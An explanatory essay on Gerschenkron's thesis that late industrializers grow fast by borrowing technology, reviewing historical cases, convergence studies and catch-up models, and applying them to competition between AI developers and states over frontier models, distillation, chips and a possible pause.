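# Gerschenkron's advantages of backwardness and catching up in the AI race

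## Gerschenkron's thesis on what late industrializers borrow and replace

The "advantages of backwardness" is a thesis in economic history that countries that industrialize late can grow unusually fast, because they can borrow existing technology and find substitutes for what they lack, especially capital. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economist from Odessa who taught at Harvard from 1948, presented it in an essay for a Chicago conference in 1951. The essay became the opening chapter of his book *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He used "backwardness" to mean how far a country lagged the leading economies when its industrialization began, without implying any judgement of its people.

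Gerschenkron's essay considers whether every country has to follow the path of Britain, the first industrializer. Karl Marx broadly thought so, writing in the preface to *Capital* that the more industrial country shows the less industrial one its own future. Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, later added dates to the idea. His summary of *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which Roberts, Hite and Chorev (2015) reprint alongside Gerschenkron's essay in *The Globalization and Development Reader*, sorts all societies into five stages that come in the same order everywhere but at different times. Rostow dates the "take-off", the stage in which steady growth becomes normal, to the two decades after 1783 in Britain, the third quarter of the nineteenth century in Germany and the quarter-century or so before 1914 in Russia. Maturity follows some sixty years after take-off begins.

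Gerschenkron called Marx's generalization a half-truth. Germany after 1850 did broadly follow England's path. But he argued that because railways and blast furnaces already exist when a late country begins to industrialize, it differs in how fast industry grows, which industries come first, how large the firms are, and who finances them. His former student Albert Fishlow (2003), in the review essay *Alexander Gerschenkron*, calls this account both anti-Marxian and anti-Rostovian because it no longer treats English history as the normal case and allows modern and backward elements to coexist in one economy.

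People who cite the thesis tend to conflate three claims: that followers, the countries behind the leader, grow faster than the leader, that they do so because they borrow, and that they eventually catch up with or overtake it. Gerschenkron argued at length for fast growth and the role of borrowing, but said much less about which country ends up ahead.

### From backlog to great spurt

In Gerschenkron's argument, a late industrializer can use technology that it did not have to invent. He called the gap between what such an economy actually does and what it could do with foreign machines and know-how "tension." The tension grows while the country stands still because the leaders keep inventing, so a country that has waited longer has more to gain from industrializing. He thought that a small prospective gain would produce no response at all, and that people would find it worthwhile to break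 through the obstacles only once the gain became large.

Gerschenkron argued that late industrializers had reason to go straight to the newest and most capital-intensive methods, even though their labour was cheap. Peasant labour is cheap in a backward country, but a stable, disciplined factory workforce that has cut its ties to the land is scarce and takes a long time to build. Labour-saving equipment therefore economizes on something the country is short of. Firms in the leading country, meanwhile, hesitated to keep modernizing their plant, out of inertia or because of the sacrifices a large investment program would impose.

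Gerschenkron's best example is iron. German blast furnaces soon became better than English ones, and by the early 1900s the furnaces of southern Russia, a still more backward region, were overtaking the German ones in equipment. This is good evidence that a follower can have newer plant than the leader, but weaker evidence about whole economies, because technology in this branch had recently advanced fast. Gerschenkron conceded that followers were slow to learn to make modern machine tools, which took very special skills, and that no country, including Germany, challenged England in cotton textiles in the nineteenth century. *Not Backward* (Lychakov, Saprykin and Vanteeva, 2020) finds that around 1908 most Russian industries produced less per worker than British ones, but that industries built or modernized under state policy in the 1890s, including southern metallurgy, matched their British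 counterparts.

Gerschenkron thought late industrialization came suddenly because industrial investments depend on one another. A railway needs coal mines, and half a railway is no use if it was meant to connect an inland town with a port. Each industry lowers costs for the others, so a country that builds one piece at a time gets little return. Growth therefore tends to stay low until many industries can start at once. When they do, output jumps, which he called the great spurt.

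### Banks and the state in place of private capital

A spurt on a broad front takes a lot of capital when the country has little of it. Gerschenkron argued that countries found substitutes for the missing prerequisites of industrial growth, and that the kind of substitute depended on how backward they were. This was probably his most original argument, since economists had tended to list the prerequisites as if a country without them had to wait.

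Britain needed no special institutions to provide long-term capital for industry, because it industrialized gradually and the money came from trade, modernized agriculture and later industry's own profits. English banks mostly made short-term loans.

France and Germany started later, with scarcer capital and larger plants to pay for, and investment banks financed their industry. The French model was the Pereire brothers' Crédit Mobilier, a bank created to finance railways, mines, factories and ports. The established bankers, above all the Rothschilds, fought it, and it collapsed in 1867. But Gerschenkron argued that the fight had by then forced the old houses to adopt its methods. The Rothschilds kept the Pereires from founding the Austrian Credit-Anstalt by founding it themselves, as an industrial bank. German banks combined this long-term investment with ordinary commercial banking. They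 rolled over nominally short-term credits and sat on companies' supervisory boards, where they influenced management as well as finance. They preferred coal, steel, electrical engineering and heavy chemicals to textiles and food, and as the banks merged, they pushed the firms they controlled into cartels.

In Russia, no bank could have raised long-term money on the scale required, because capital was too scarce, public distrust was too deep, and fraudulent bankruptcy was close to normal business practice. The state raised the money instead, through taxation. From the mid-1880s, and most energetically in the 1890s under the finance minister Sergei Witte, the government built railways and gave domestic suppliers high-priced orders, subsidies and guaranteed profits. Gerschenkron (1947), in *The Rate of Industrial Growth in Russia Since 1885*, reports that British firms were offering rails at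 75 kopeks per pood (about 16 kilograms) when construction of the Siberian railway began. The government accepted a domestic tender at 2 rubles, more than two and a half times as much, and advanced several million rubles to expand output. Peasants bore much of the burden. They paid almost seven times as much tax per acre as estate owners, and the number of farms without a horse rose by 22 percent between 1888 and the turn of the century.

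Historians usually quote Gerschenkron's figure of about 8 percent a year for Russian industrial growth in the 1890s. In his 1947 article, he fitted exponential trends to an index that Nikolai Kondratiev's research institute had published in 1926. The index covered industries with 53 percent of Russia's industrial workers and left out machinery, so he thought it might slightly understate growth. Suhara (2018), in *An Estimation of Production Indices for Industry and Agriculture in Imperial Russia*, compares the available estimates and finds lower averages, between 4.8 and 6.7 percent a year, for 1887–1913, a period that includes the slump after 1900. All of these series cover only factories and leave out handicrafts, which probably grew more slowly.

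In a footnote to the 1947 article, Gerschenkron took Russian industrial output as 6.9 percent of American output and very roughly estimated the absolute gap between the two countries. American industry produced 8.4 billion dollars' worth more than Russian industry in 1885 and nearly 35 billion more in 1913, both in 1937 dollars. The gap therefore about quadrupled over the decades that included Russia's great spurt. A country can grow fast from a small base and still fall further behind in absolute terms, which is one reason to separate the claim that latecomers grow fast from the claim that they catch up with the leader.

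The essay's neatest comparison is between the two halves of a single state, Austria-Hungary. Banks could promote industry in the more advanced Austrian half, but they proved inadequate in Hungary, where the government stepped in around 1900. It first favoured textiles, then gradually shifted towards heavy industry, as the German banks and the Russian ministries had done.

The substitutes also became less necessary as industry grew. Once German firms were strong, they began to deal with several banks at once, and some of the largest founded their own. In Russia after 1907, the state's role shrank while industry kept growing, and banks run like Germany's took over part of that role. Gerschenkron saw this as Russia reaching the less backward stage that Germany had been in earlier.

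Gerschenkron also thought the promise of better resource allocation was too dull to carry people through the upheaval of industrialization, so late industrializers relied on stronger beliefs. These were Saint-Simon's utopian socialism among French bankers, nationalism in Germany, and in Russia a form of Marxism that presented capitalism as a historical necessity.

### The six propositions

In the postscript to the 1962 book Gerschenkron boiled all this down to six propositions, which Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, lists in full. In plain words, the more backward a country was when it began to industrialize,

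1. the more likely its industry was to start with a sudden great spurt and fast growth of manufacturing output;
2. the more its industrialization stressed large plants and large firms;
3. the more it stressed producers' goods, such as steel and machinery, over consumers' goods;
4. the heavier the pressure on what the population could consume;
5. the larger the part that special institutions played in supplying new industries with capital and direction, and the more coercive and comprehensive those institutions were;
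6. the less likely agriculture was to help by offering industry a growing market based on rising farm productivity.

The list omits borrowed technology, the centre of the 1951 essay, and contains no statement that a follower reaches the leader. All six propositions describe what industrialization looked like where it happened, which leaves open how likely it was to happen at all. This last gap is important because, as Lin points out, most poor countries fell further behind during the twentieth century. The list is also difficult to test, because countries must be ranked by backwardness without looking at the banks and ministries whose role the ranking should predict.

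### Conditions and failures

Gerschenkron thought a backward country could industrialize only if it had usable natural resources and first removed the major institutional obstacles, particularly serfdom and political fragmentation. Even removing them might not be enough. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, but its industry grew slowly for almost 25 years afterwards.

Denmark did not fit the pattern. It was still very backward in the middle of the nineteenth century, yet it had no spurt and no special emphasis on heavy industry. Gerschenkron explained this by Denmark's lack of natural resources and by the nearby English market, which made better farming the more attractive option. The explanation is plausible, but the thesis becomes hard to refute if any country without a spurt can be said to have lacked the right kind of challenge.

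Austria is more awkward, because the 1951 essay places its western regions among the successes of bank-led industrialization. Gerschenkron later treated Austria as a failed case, but Fishlow notes that the failure never became a central part of the theory. Fishlow also finds too little in the theory about the classes and interests that compete to control an interventionist state. Political economists had already begun to address this. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), for example, models elites that block new technology for fear of losing power.

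Gerschenkron was blunter about the dangers of delay than many who quote him. Medicine reaches poor countries more cheaply than industry does, so population can grow faster than output. State-led spurts can also hinder later growth. Peter the Great tightened serfdom to pay for Western techniques and an army, and serfdom later became the main obstacle to Russian growth. Gerschenkron regarded the Soviet government as a product of the same backwardness, one that kept power partly by making forced industrialization look like a task nobody else could perform. He also warned against applying the lessons of the nineteenth century to the twentieth without close attention to what had changed.

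### Veblen and Trotsky

Other writers had described the advantages of industrializing late before Gerschenkron. Thorstein Veblen, the American economist and sociologist, argued in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) that Germany took over English machine technology ready-made, while England, having industrialized first, was held back by its older equipment. Gerschenkron credited Veblen with stressing the role of borrowing. Leon Trotsky wrote of the "privilege of historic backwardness", by which a late country can skip stages and adopt the latest methods, as Russia did when it built giant modern factories amid peasant farming. Trotsky thought this mixture explained why workers, rather than the weak middle class, would lead the Russian revolution. Gerschenkron added that the kind of institution that replaced missing capital depended on how backward the country was, a claim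 that can be checked country by country.

### The same question about AI

In AI, the leader is whoever has the best frontier model (frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time). A follower may be a company or a state. Leaders and followers both need compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. A follower can borrow some things almost for free. It can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Other things may be harder to get. Gerschenkron's latecomers could import the leader's machines, but an AI follower cannot import the best chips if its suppliers are not allowed to sell them to it.

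For developers, the question is whether a company that is behind can close the gap by copying or will only stay a fixed distance behind. For states, it is whether public money and direction can substitute for missing private capital, chips or expertise, as Witte's railway orders substituted for a capital market, and how heavily this would burden everyone else in the country.

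## Tests of the thesis in economic history and growth data

Gerschenkron argued from case histories and gave no formula for ranking countries by backwardness. Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first quantitative test of the thesis, on European countries that followed England into industry. He measured backwardness by income per head, the share of workers in agriculture, and how late the great spurt came. For the first two measures, he compared each country with England at the time of that country's spurt. He left England out of the sample because it had no earlier industrializer to borrow from.

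Barsby tested only three of Gerschenkron's six propositions, because he lacked adequate data on consumption and plant size and because the importance of a bank or a ministry is hard to quantify. According to Gardiner (2022), in *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied ...?*, the propositions about fast manufacturing growth and producers' goods held for Europe. The one about agriculture failed, because farm productivity did not grow more slowly in the more backward countries.

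Two of Barsby's rank correlations complicate the thesis's successes. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other.) Countries whose spurts came later tended to have a larger share of producers' goods in their industry when the spurt began (0.94), so the emphasis on steel and machinery partly predated the spurt. They also tended to start with less manufacturing output per head (−0.89), and a country with very little industry can double it by building a few mills, whether or not it borrows anything. Both coefficients and their significance levels are consistent with a sample of six countries, which is small enough for one unusual country to change a correlation substantially.

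In a second study, *Great Spurts and the Experience of Non-European Countries* (1973), Barsby tested the same three propositions outside Europe, on a sample that included Australia and South Africa. He concluded that the thesis did not extend to them. Gerschenkron had warned in 1967 against applying it worldwide. In a school prize essay, Gardiner repeated the exercise for China, Brazil, Australia, South Africa and India, with the United States as the standard, and also found no relationship. The figures are rough. China and India were the most backward of the five by income and by farm employment, but Chinese manufacturing output more than quadrupled in the decade after 1980, while Indian manufacturing output rose by 39 percent in the decade after 1982.

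Historians have also re-examined Gerschenkron's individual cases. German banks are the most important because they are his main example of substitution. If banks made up for scarce capital, a firm with close ties to one should have been able to invest even when its own cash ran short. In *Relationship Banking, Liquidity, and Investment in the German Industrialization* (1998), Caroline Fohlin found that such firms depended on their own cash to invest about as much as other firms did. Her data cover established companies in the decade before the First World War, so the banks may have done more in the 1850s and 1860s, when German industry was young.

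Neither Barsby nor Fohlin measured how much technology a country borrowed. Barsby also ranked only countries in which he could identify a great spurt, so he could not say how often backwardness leads to one. Economists who worked with much larger growth datasets ran into the same problem.

### Baumol's sixteen countries and De Long's twenty-two

Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, used the long-run estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison for sixteen industrial countries. He compared each country's output per hour of work in 1870 with its growth over the next 109 years and fitted this line:

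growth in percent a year = 5.25 − 0.75 × ln(output per hour in 1870)

The slope of −0.75 means that a country half as productive as another in 1870 grew about half a percentage point a year faster, enough to reach 88 percent of the other's level by 1979. The line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in growth rates. In 1870 Australia, the most productive country, produced about eight times as much per hour as Japan, the least productive. By 1979 the United States was the leader, and it produced about twice as much per hour as Japan.

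Baumol, who cited Gerschenkron, attributed this catch-up to imitation. Firms in industrial countries sell competing products, so they have to copy one another's innovations, and those furthest behind have the most to copy. This is a reasonable guess, but the regression includes only starting productivity and growth, so its results would look the same if the followers had caught up for some other reason.

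Baumol did not claim that all countries converge. When he plotted growth against initial income for 72 countries over 1950–80, the slope was slightly positive. Income per head grew by 1.5 percent a year in the low-income group and by 3.1 percent in the industrial one. He suggested that education was part of the reason, as was product mix, since a country that makes no cars gains nothing from a better car-building robot.

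In *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* (1987, published in revised form in 1988), De Long objected that the result for the sixteen countries was almost guaranteed. Maddison had set out to study successful capitalist economies, so he chose countries that were rich by the late twentieth century. A country that was poor in 1870 could qualify only by growing fast, while one that was already rich could grow slowly and still qualify.

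Three countries from De Long's data show the error of testing convergence only on countries that ended up rich. In 1870, income per head in 1975 dollars was roughly 1,214 in Britain, 665 in Norway and 637 in Portugal. By 1979 it was 5,166 in Britain, 6,475 in Norway and 2,845 in Portugal. A sample of countries that were rich in 1979 includes Britain and Norway, and shows the poorer one overtaking the richer. It excludes Portugal, which started almost level with Norway but had only a little over half of Britain's income per head in both years.

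De Long therefore chose countries by their income in 1870, including every country at least as rich as Finland was then. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. These were plausible candidates at the time. Four of the five countries that had received the most British and French investment per head by 1913 are among his twenty-two.

De Long also changed the measure, so his slopes cannot be compared directly with Baumol's −0.75. He compared the logarithm of income per head in 1870 with its total change up to 1979. On that scale, a slope of −1 means the initial gaps have vanished, 0 means they have persisted on average, and a positive number means they have widened. The slope is −0.995, or almost complete convergence, for Maddison's sixteen countries and −0.566 for De Long's twenty-two.

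De Long needed a second correction to remove the remaining convergence. If a historian's estimate of a country's income in 1870 is too low, the estimate of its growth since then is too high by the same amount, so measurement error alone makes poor countries appear to grow faster. When De Long assumed that errors in the 1870 figures were as large as the unexplained variation in the regression, the slope became +0.110, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With half that error variance, it was −0.292. The slope also depends heavily on which countries are included. Under the larger error assumption, adding Japan moves it to −0.314 and dropping Australia moves it to +0.769.

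The spread of incomes is easier to trust. Among Maddison's sixteen countries, the standard deviation of log income fell from 0.411 in 1870 to 0.145 in 1979, but among De Long's twenty-two it rose slightly, from 0.315 to 0.329. So the selection of countries accounts for much of Baumol's result, and possible errors in the nineteenth-century data could explain most of the rest. Baumol accepted the basic criticism, and had already reported in a footnote to his 1986 article that the countries that were richest in 1950 converged afterwards, though less strongly.

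### Social capability

Moses Abramovitz, an economic historian at Stanford, proposed an explanation for why Norway caught up and Portugal did not in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). He argued that a technological lag gives a country the potential for fast growth only if it also has "social capability", meaning education and technical skill together with workable commercial, financial and political institutions. Social capability is close to absorptive capacity, the skills, organizations and equipment needed to put borrowed technology to use, but it applies to a whole society. The technology had been available to copy for decades before the Second World War, but Abramovitz found, as De Long notes, that even Maddison's sixteen countries converged almost entirely after it.

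It is hard to tell which countries have social capability before they grow. De Long tested two possible indicators, democracy and religion, on his twenty-two countries. Democracy between 1950 and 1980 was associated with faster growth, but democracy in 1870 was not, so growth may have produced the democracy. Religion in 1870 did predict growth. Countries with a Protestant establishment that year were more than a third richer in 1979 than Catholic ones with the same starting income. De Long did not think religion was necessarily the cause, and he pointed out that neither Japan nor Italy owed its fast growth to Protestantism. Abramovitz's idea is surely right in general terms, but it is much more useful for explaining past successes than for predicting which countries will succeed next.

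### Convergence since the 1990s

For most of the twentieth century, economists who included poor countries in their data found no tendency for them to catch up. But Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. "Unconditional" means the result holds without adjusting for schooling, policy or institutions. American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and nine times in 2017.

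De Long's objection does not apply to their sample, because it includes countries whether or not they succeeded and leaves out only very small ones and oil producers. But they estimated convergence at only 0.425 percent a year for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, a typical developing country needs about 170 years to close half the gap between its present income and its long-run level. Earlier studies had found about 2 percent a year among American states and among economies open to trade, which halves the gap in 35 years.

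Most of the change came from faster growth in poor countries, much of it because fewer of their economies collapsed. Incomes shrank in 42 percent of low-income countries in the 1980s and in 16 percent in the 2010s. Avoiding collapse is different from gaining an advantage by borrowing technology.

An advantage of backwardness should be easiest to find in manufacturing, where foreign machines and methods are easiest to use. In *Unconditional Convergence* (2011), Rodrik used United Nations surveys that divide manufacturing into up to 127 industries, and found that industries further behind the frontier closed the gap at 3.0 to 5.6 percent a year. Machinery converged fastest and textiles and clothing slowest, although Gerschenkron had remarked that followers were slow to learn machine-building. Rodrik's published article of 2013 put the main estimate at 2.9 percent. He attributed the slower progress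 of whole economies to the small share of workers in modern factories.

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026), in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, cast serious doubt on Rodrik's evidence that manufacturing converges. They used newer data that include small and unregistered firms, covering 68 countries between 1990 and 2018. Whole economies converged at 0.76 percent a year, so a country with a tenth of the leaders' productivity in 1990 would have reached about 16 percent of it by 2018. Manufacturing showed no significant convergence. To rule out differences in countries or dates as the explanation, they compared the two datasets for the same 48 countries over 1995–2005. Rodrik's data showed convergence of about 1.8 percent a year, while theirs showed divergence of about 1 percent.

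Rodrik had warned that his finding applied only to formal manufacturing, and Herrendorf and colleagues argue that it is unreliable even there. Registered firms in poor countries employ many workers off the books and probably leave them out of survey answers, which makes output per worker look too high. The surveys' coverage also changes over time, and measured productivity tended to rise where coverage fell. Once they dropped the countries with large falls in coverage, Rodrik's convergence was no longer statistically significant. The best evidence that poor countries' manufacturing as a whole catches up automatically therefore no longer looks sound, although some individual factories and industries did catch up, as southern Russian metallurgy had done.

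Even the slow convergence of whole economies may be over. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (November 2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that the developing world is falling behind again. In her account, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialized under unusual conditions. The United States gave them military protection, aid, technology and access to its market, and tolerated their protectionism because it wanted strong allies in the Cold War. Today governments restrict trade and technology on security grounds, and climate and labour rules raise the cost of selling to rich countries. Patel and colleagues' data end in 2019 and those of Herrendorf and colleagues in 2018, so neither study can show whether convergence has stopped since. Liu's argument does show that Gerschenkron assumed the leader would let the follower borrow its technology.

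### Rulers who block technology, and latecomers who copy only technology

A model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, published in its final form in 2006, offers a formal version of Fishlow's complaint that Gerschenkron neglected the interests competing to control the state. In the model, elites may block new technology because new industry makes a country richer but can also create rivals who remove the ruler. In simplified terms, suppose holding power is worth R to the ruler, a new technology raises the chance of losing it by d, and the ruler's share of the economic gain is G. The ruler blocks the technology when d × R is larger than G.

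In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers block industrialization when they face little political competition but feel insecure. A ruler whom nobody can remove has little reason to block it, because industrializing barely changes the risk of losing power. A ruler with strong competitors may be more likely to lose power by not industrializing. A foreign military threat also makes blocking less attractive, because a country without industry may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain and Germany industrialized while the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it for much of the nineteenth century.

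Gerschenkron thought that the growing gap between what a country had and what it could have would eventually force a breakthrough. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a larger gap may instead frighten the ruler, since catching up would bring more change. A defender of Gerschenkron can answer that the Russian state pushed industry hard in the 1890s. Acemoglu and Robinson reasonably reply that Russia had lost the Crimean War and its rulers feared losing another war. But their model then depends heavily on judging in hindsight how threatened a ruler felt.

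The Chinese-Australian economist Yang Xiaokai worried that borrowing technology could harm latecomers, a danger he called the "curse to the latecomer" in a 2002 lecture in Beijing. He argued that technology is easier to imitate than institutions, because institutional reform hurts people with power. A latecomer can therefore grow fast on borrowed technology while putting off reform, but the neglected problems damage growth later. One of his examples was the late Qing dynasty, which acquired Western weapons and factories under official control, left its political system alone and lost a war to Japan in 1895. Yang wanted latecomers to adopt constitutional government first.

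Justin Lin replied that constitutional reform was neither necessary nor sufficient for catching up. South Korea and Taiwan grew fast under authoritarian governments, while many Latin American countries did not grow fast despite having constitutions modelled on the American one. Lin blamed bad institutions largely on poor choices of development strategy. A poor country that insists on capital-intensive heavy industry has to rig prices, grant monopolies and rescue firms that could not survive on their own. A country that starts with industries suited to its cheap labour needs fewer of these distortions and can reform them gradually as it gets richer.

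Yang could answer that his theory predicts decades of fast growth, with problems coming later, when there is less left to copy and a country has to change its strategy. Lin could point out that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and went on growing, so early copying did not trap them. Lin's argument is stronger on whether reform must come first. Yang's warning still supports a weaker claim, that fast growth through copying is poor evidence that a country will be able to do without it.

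### Battleships, stealth fighters and AI

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli raise a different objection in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019). They accept that copying was once easy, but argue that modern weapons have become too complex for it. These weapons have many more parts that affect one another, so a small flaw in one part can spoil the whole weapon. Experienced teams learned to avoid such flaws by trial and error and could not write down everything they learned, so stolen drawings provide only part of what a copier needs.

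The first case is the battleship race before the First World War. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, and tried to keep the design secret. Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, entered service three years later. It had smaller guns and old-fashioned piston engines, but later German ships closed the gap. Germany could catch up because its steel and engineering firms already had most of the skills needed to build battleships.

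The second case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China had advantages that Germany lacked, including cyber-espionage, foreign expertise and access to a global market for components. Its J-20 nevertheless entered service only in 2017, and the early aircraft used Russian engines. Jet engines illustrate the argument well because their blades must survive extreme heat and stress, and an engineer can know the blades' shape and alloy without knowing how to make them reliably.

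Germany and China started from different positions, which complicates the comparison. In 1906 Germany was one of the most advanced industrial countries in the world, and British yards were already using armour made by a process from the German firm Krupp. China was much further behind when it began its fighter program. The follower's starting point may therefore explain some of the difference between three years and twelve, with complexity explaining the rest. A twelve-year delay may be long enough to matter in an arms race, but it is not a permanent failure.

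The argument carries over to AI only if most of what makes a frontier model good is know-how that stays inside the leading developer, such as how to keep a very large training run stable, or which data to use and in what order. Small mistakes in these things would also have to have serious consequences, and experience from ordinary software work would have to be of little help. The know-how would also have to keep getting harder to acquire, faster than publications, departing employees and better tools spread it.

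Unlike an F-22 fighter, a trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who obtains it and has enough compute can run it at full strength. Distillation gives a follower less, because it imitates the model's behaviour without revealing the methods that produced it. The chips are much more like jet engines, which are hard to copy. A follower could therefore find it easy to copy today's model but still be unable to make the chips or train the model it would need to take the lead.

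## Models of catching up and what they imply for AI

Economists usually describe catching up by borrowing with an equation that Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Let T be the level of the best available technology and A the level that the follower actually uses. Then

yearly increase in A = c × (T − A)

The number c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year, and it stands for absorptive capacity. Nelson and Phelps took it to depend on education, since better-educated farmers tended to adopt productive new methods sooner. The term T − A represents Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness.

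Suppose that c is 5 percent a year and that the frontier advances by 2 percent a year. A follower at half the frontier's level grows by 5 percent a year, much faster than the leader. As it gets closer it has less to borrow, so its growth slows, and it stops gaining once its growth has fallen to 2 percent. If g is the frontier's growth rate, this happens when c × (T − A) = g × A, which gives

A / T = c / (c + g)

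With these numbers, the follower settles at 71 percent of the frontier. Doubling c raises that level to 83 percent, while doubling the frontier's growth rate instead lowers it to 56 percent. Borrowing alone cannot bring the follower to parity, because at parity it would have nothing to borrow while the leader kept moving. A follower that wants to draw level or overtake therefore has to invent something itself. Even if the leader stopped, borrowing would close only 5 percent of the remaining gap each year and never all of it.

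The equation probably overstates how fast the poorest countries grow. It has a country grow faster the further it falls behind, so the gap can't keep widening forever. Suppose instead that absorptive capacity is proportional to A / T, because a country with little technology also has few engineers. Growth from borrowing is then c × (1 − A / T), which can never exceed c. If the frontier grows faster than c, a follower that only borrows falls further behind every year. This version better fits the twentieth century, when most poor countries fell further behind.

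### From copying to inventing

Copying and inventing may also need different institutions. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled this in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006). In their model, a country far from the frontier gains most from large investments by established firms with experienced managers, even if some of those managers are mediocre. Protection and long-term finance help these firms invest. Near the frontier, growth depends more on original ideas, so it becomes more important for able managers and new firms to be able to replace weak ones.

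An example with made-up numbers shows how this can become a trap. Let x be a country's technology as a fraction of the frontier. Over a decade, institutions suited to copying take x to 0.30 + 0.60x, while institutions suited to inventing take it to 0.10 + 0.90x. A country at 0.20 reaches 0.42 by copying but only 0.28 by inventing. Above about 0.67, inventing is better. A country that keeps its copying institutions stalls at 0.75, while one that switches can approach 1.

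The country may fail to switch because the firms that grew large under protection have the money and influence to preserve that protection. Gerschenkron was more hopeful, since he thought successful industries stopped needing support from banks and ministries. South Korea and Taiwan show that countries can escape, so the trap depends more on politics than on the arithmetic. The trap explains how the same subsidies and protected firms can look wise in one decade and harmful a few decades later.

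Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, give a current version of the theory, in which individual firms decide how much technology to adopt. In it, every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate, because a country that grew more slowly would fall so far behind that borrowing technology became easy, and one that grew faster would run out of technology to borrow. Countries differ permanently in how far behind the frontier they settle. Weak schooling, poor management and barriers to new technology lower absorptive capacity, and bad institutions and scarce credit slow adoption further. A successful reform therefore speeds up growth only for a time, but permanently raises the country's relative income.

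Absorptive capacity involves more than knowing about a technology. Acemoglu and colleagues cite experiments in western Kenya in which farmers passed up fertilizer that looked profitable but bought it when offered free delivery just after the harvest. The theory's weakness is that nobody observes absorptive capacity directly, so anyone can explain a country that stays poor by saying that its capacity must be low. Acemoglu and colleagues' own evidence consists of correlations, such as richer countries using telegrams more in 1900 and the internet more in 2000, and they accept that these do not establish causes.

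They also discuss "inappropriate technology", meaning frontier methods that suit the leader's conditions but not the borrower's. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives examples from medicine. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam. A tool that screens for eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In each case the borrower could get the technology easily but still had to adapt it.

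### Gan's model of an AI leader and follower

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an equation of the same form to study whether rival states could agree to pause frontier AI. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where a model can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Unlike Nelson and Phelps, he lets the follower do research of its own:

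follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.1063 × capability gap

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader through any channel. Gan measures how far behind the follower is in three ways, which give quite different impressions of the same follower. The capability gap is the difference in ability at one moment, which is 0.0585 at the start of his main example. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today, which is 12 months.

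At the start, the follower gains 0.1063 × 0.0585 = 0.0062 a month from borrowing and about 0.0014 from its own research, so borrowing supplies 81 percent of its progress. Its total speed of 0.0076 equals the leader's speed six months earlier, but the leader has since accelerated to 0.0123.

Now hold the leader's speed and the follower's own research constant. The follower falls further behind, which gives it more to borrow and speeds it up, until it moves as fast as the leader:

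0.0014 + 0.1063 × gap = 0.0123, so gap ≈ 0.103

The gap widens by about three-quarters and then stops growing. By then, borrowing supplies 89 percent of the follower's progress. A follower can therefore copy successfully every month and still only match the leader's pace.

If the leader halts, the follower does catch up, but slowly, because it has less to borrow as it gets closer. With own research fixed at 0.0014 a month,

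catch-up time = ln(1 + 0.0062 / 0.0014) / 0.1063 ≈ 16 months

The follower closes the first half of the gap in about 5 months and the second half in about 11 more. In Gan's full model, it closes the whole gap in 12 months because its compute keeps growing and better models speed up its research.

A follower that relies less on borrowing catches up sooner. Gan varies how much the follower borrows but always starts it six months behind. In the first four cases below, it also starts at the same speed.

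| Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Share of initial progress from borrowing | Catch-up time if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 months |

In the last case, the follower has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing. It needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that the leader made in the past six, because it starts with the compute that the leader had only at the end of that period. An observer who knew only that a follower was six months behind could not tell whether it would need 4.4 months or 12 to catch a leader that had stopped.

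The lag of 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time of roughly 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements, and Gan chose the rates of diffusion and own research to fit them. The 81 percent share therefore follows from an assumed catch-up time, and it is also sensitive to the assumed lag. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies that borrowing supplies 94 percent of progress if the follower is four months behind and 58 percent if it is eight months behind. The model is useful mainly for showing how these quantities depend on one another.

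The capability gap grows much larger if AI speeds up AI research. Gan assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the top of his scale as at the bottom, so the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and only three for the second. The gap then has no time to settle at 0.103. Running his equation forward with both developers at full speed gives a gap of roughly 0.65 when the leader finishes in month 18. That is eleven times the initial gap, even though the follower's calendar lag has shrunk to about five months.

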